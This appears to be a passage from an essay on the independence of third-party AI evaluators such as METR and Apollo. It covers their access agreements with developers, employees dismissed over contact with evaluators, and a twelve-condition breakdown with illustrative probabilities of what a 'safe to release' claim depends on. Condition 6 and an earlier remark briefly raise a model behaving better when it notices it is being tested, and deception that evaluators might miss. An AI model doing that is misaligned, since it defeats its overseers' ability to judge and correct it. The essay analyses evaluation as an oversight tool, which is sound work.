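Goodfire's case is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz also thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

A developer can dismiss an evaluator by not renewing its agreement, since no federal rule requires developers to have an evaluator. An evaluator that wants to return next year therefore has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money. METR has some protection against this because it works for rival developers and has a reputation to keep. But working for rivals also makes METR a common cause of failure. If its methods overlook some kind of deception, both Anthropic and OpenAI may get a clean report.

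The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and office space, and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The company can still withhold evidence, as it did with METR's report on AI research. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs agrees that the access is a real step, but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts them with the large rotating teams that examine banks. He objects to treating six people's findings as assurance about a whole company.

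Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak, which would make them a poor source of evidence whoever is right about the dismissals.

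Much of what Apollo can publish about OpenAI depends on the wording of their agreement. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

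### What public commitments are good for

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's scheme falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the scheme as meeting the White House accord, a weaker commitment, and did not mention the pledge. This supports the critics who regard voluntary promises as publicity. But it also supports the companies' defenders, because Mowshowitz could not have made the comparison if Altman had not made his pledge in public.

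Public promises can also have legal consequences. The FTC could act against TRUSTe for skipping re-checks because the company had promised them, even though no law required them. A developer that advertises independent evaluators and then obstructs them might face a similar charge. Enforcement is slow, as it was in TRUSTe's case, and it works only if the promise is specific. It would be easier to prove that a company skipped an annual inspection than that it failed to be transparent.

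Evidence from embedded evaluators is also better than a company's promises, because evaluators who can read training records don't have to take the company's word about them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers supplied models and private information, and approved what METR could disclose. Apollo's terms go further in one respect, because readers will learn when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. They won't see the missing evidence, but they can lower their confidence.

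### What one reassuring sentence depends on

Suppose a developer announces that "a trusted evaluator tested this model and it is safe to release". The evaluator is a nonprofit that spent a month on the tests, rented its test environment from a vendor that also serves other evaluators, and used one of the developer's older models to mark long answers. The announcement lacks support if any of the following twelve conditions is not met.

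| | What must hold | What it depends on | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers get the same model that the evaluator tested | Developer | Employer |
| 2 | The evaluator saw the important records of training and internal use | Developer | Employer |
| 3 | Staff answered the evaluator's questions truthfully and fully | Developer's staff | Employer |
| 4 | The test tasks and answer keys are sound | Evaluator | Nothing, if it wrote its own |
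| 5 | The test environment works and is sealed | Vendor | Supplier, with other evaluators |
| 6 | The model didn't behave better because it noticed the test | The model | Method, with everyone who judges by behaviour |
| 7 | The long answers got the right marks | Developer's older model | Supplier, with the model being tested |
| 8 | The evaluator had enough skill and time | Evaluator | Nothing |
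| 9 | Redactions hid nothing that would change the reader's verdict | Developer | Employer |
| 10 | The threshold for "safe" is in the right place | Developer | Employer |
| 11 | The safeguards still work after release, including the vetting of trusted customers | Developer | Employer |
| 12 | Managers would have delayed the release after a bad result | Developer's managers | Employer |

Seven of the twelve conditions depend on the developer's employees. Another three share a supplier or a method, and only two depend on the evaluator alone.

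To see what a second evaluator would add, suppose that each condition fails 2% of the time, independently of the others. The 2% is invented and serves only to compare the arrangements. With one evaluator, the announcement lacks support with probability

1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215, or 21.5%.

Suppose a second evaluator tests the model too, and one sound test is enough to reveal a problem. If it rents the same environment, uses the same model to mark answers and also judges by behaviour, it provides a backup only for conditions 4 and 8. The figure falls to 18.4%. If it has its own environment and its own graders, and examines the model's internals as Goodfire does, it backs up all of conditions 4 to 8, and the figure falls to 14.0%. But even a hundred such evaluators could not bring it below

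1 − 0.98⁷ = 0.132, or 13.2%,

because the seven conditions that depend on the developer remain. A failure of one of them doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and a badly tested model may be harmless. It does mean that the announcement gives no good reason to think so.

The developer can improve the evidence for several of these conditions. It could publish a fingerprint of the tested model and let the evaluator check that the model customers use has the same fingerprint. An embedded evaluator can read the training records and question staff, which helps with conditions 2 and 3. For condition 12, the developer can state before the tests which result would delay the release, so that outsiders can at least see whether it kept its word. Somebody will still have to use their judgement to set the threshold in condition 10, but that person doesn't have to work for the developer.
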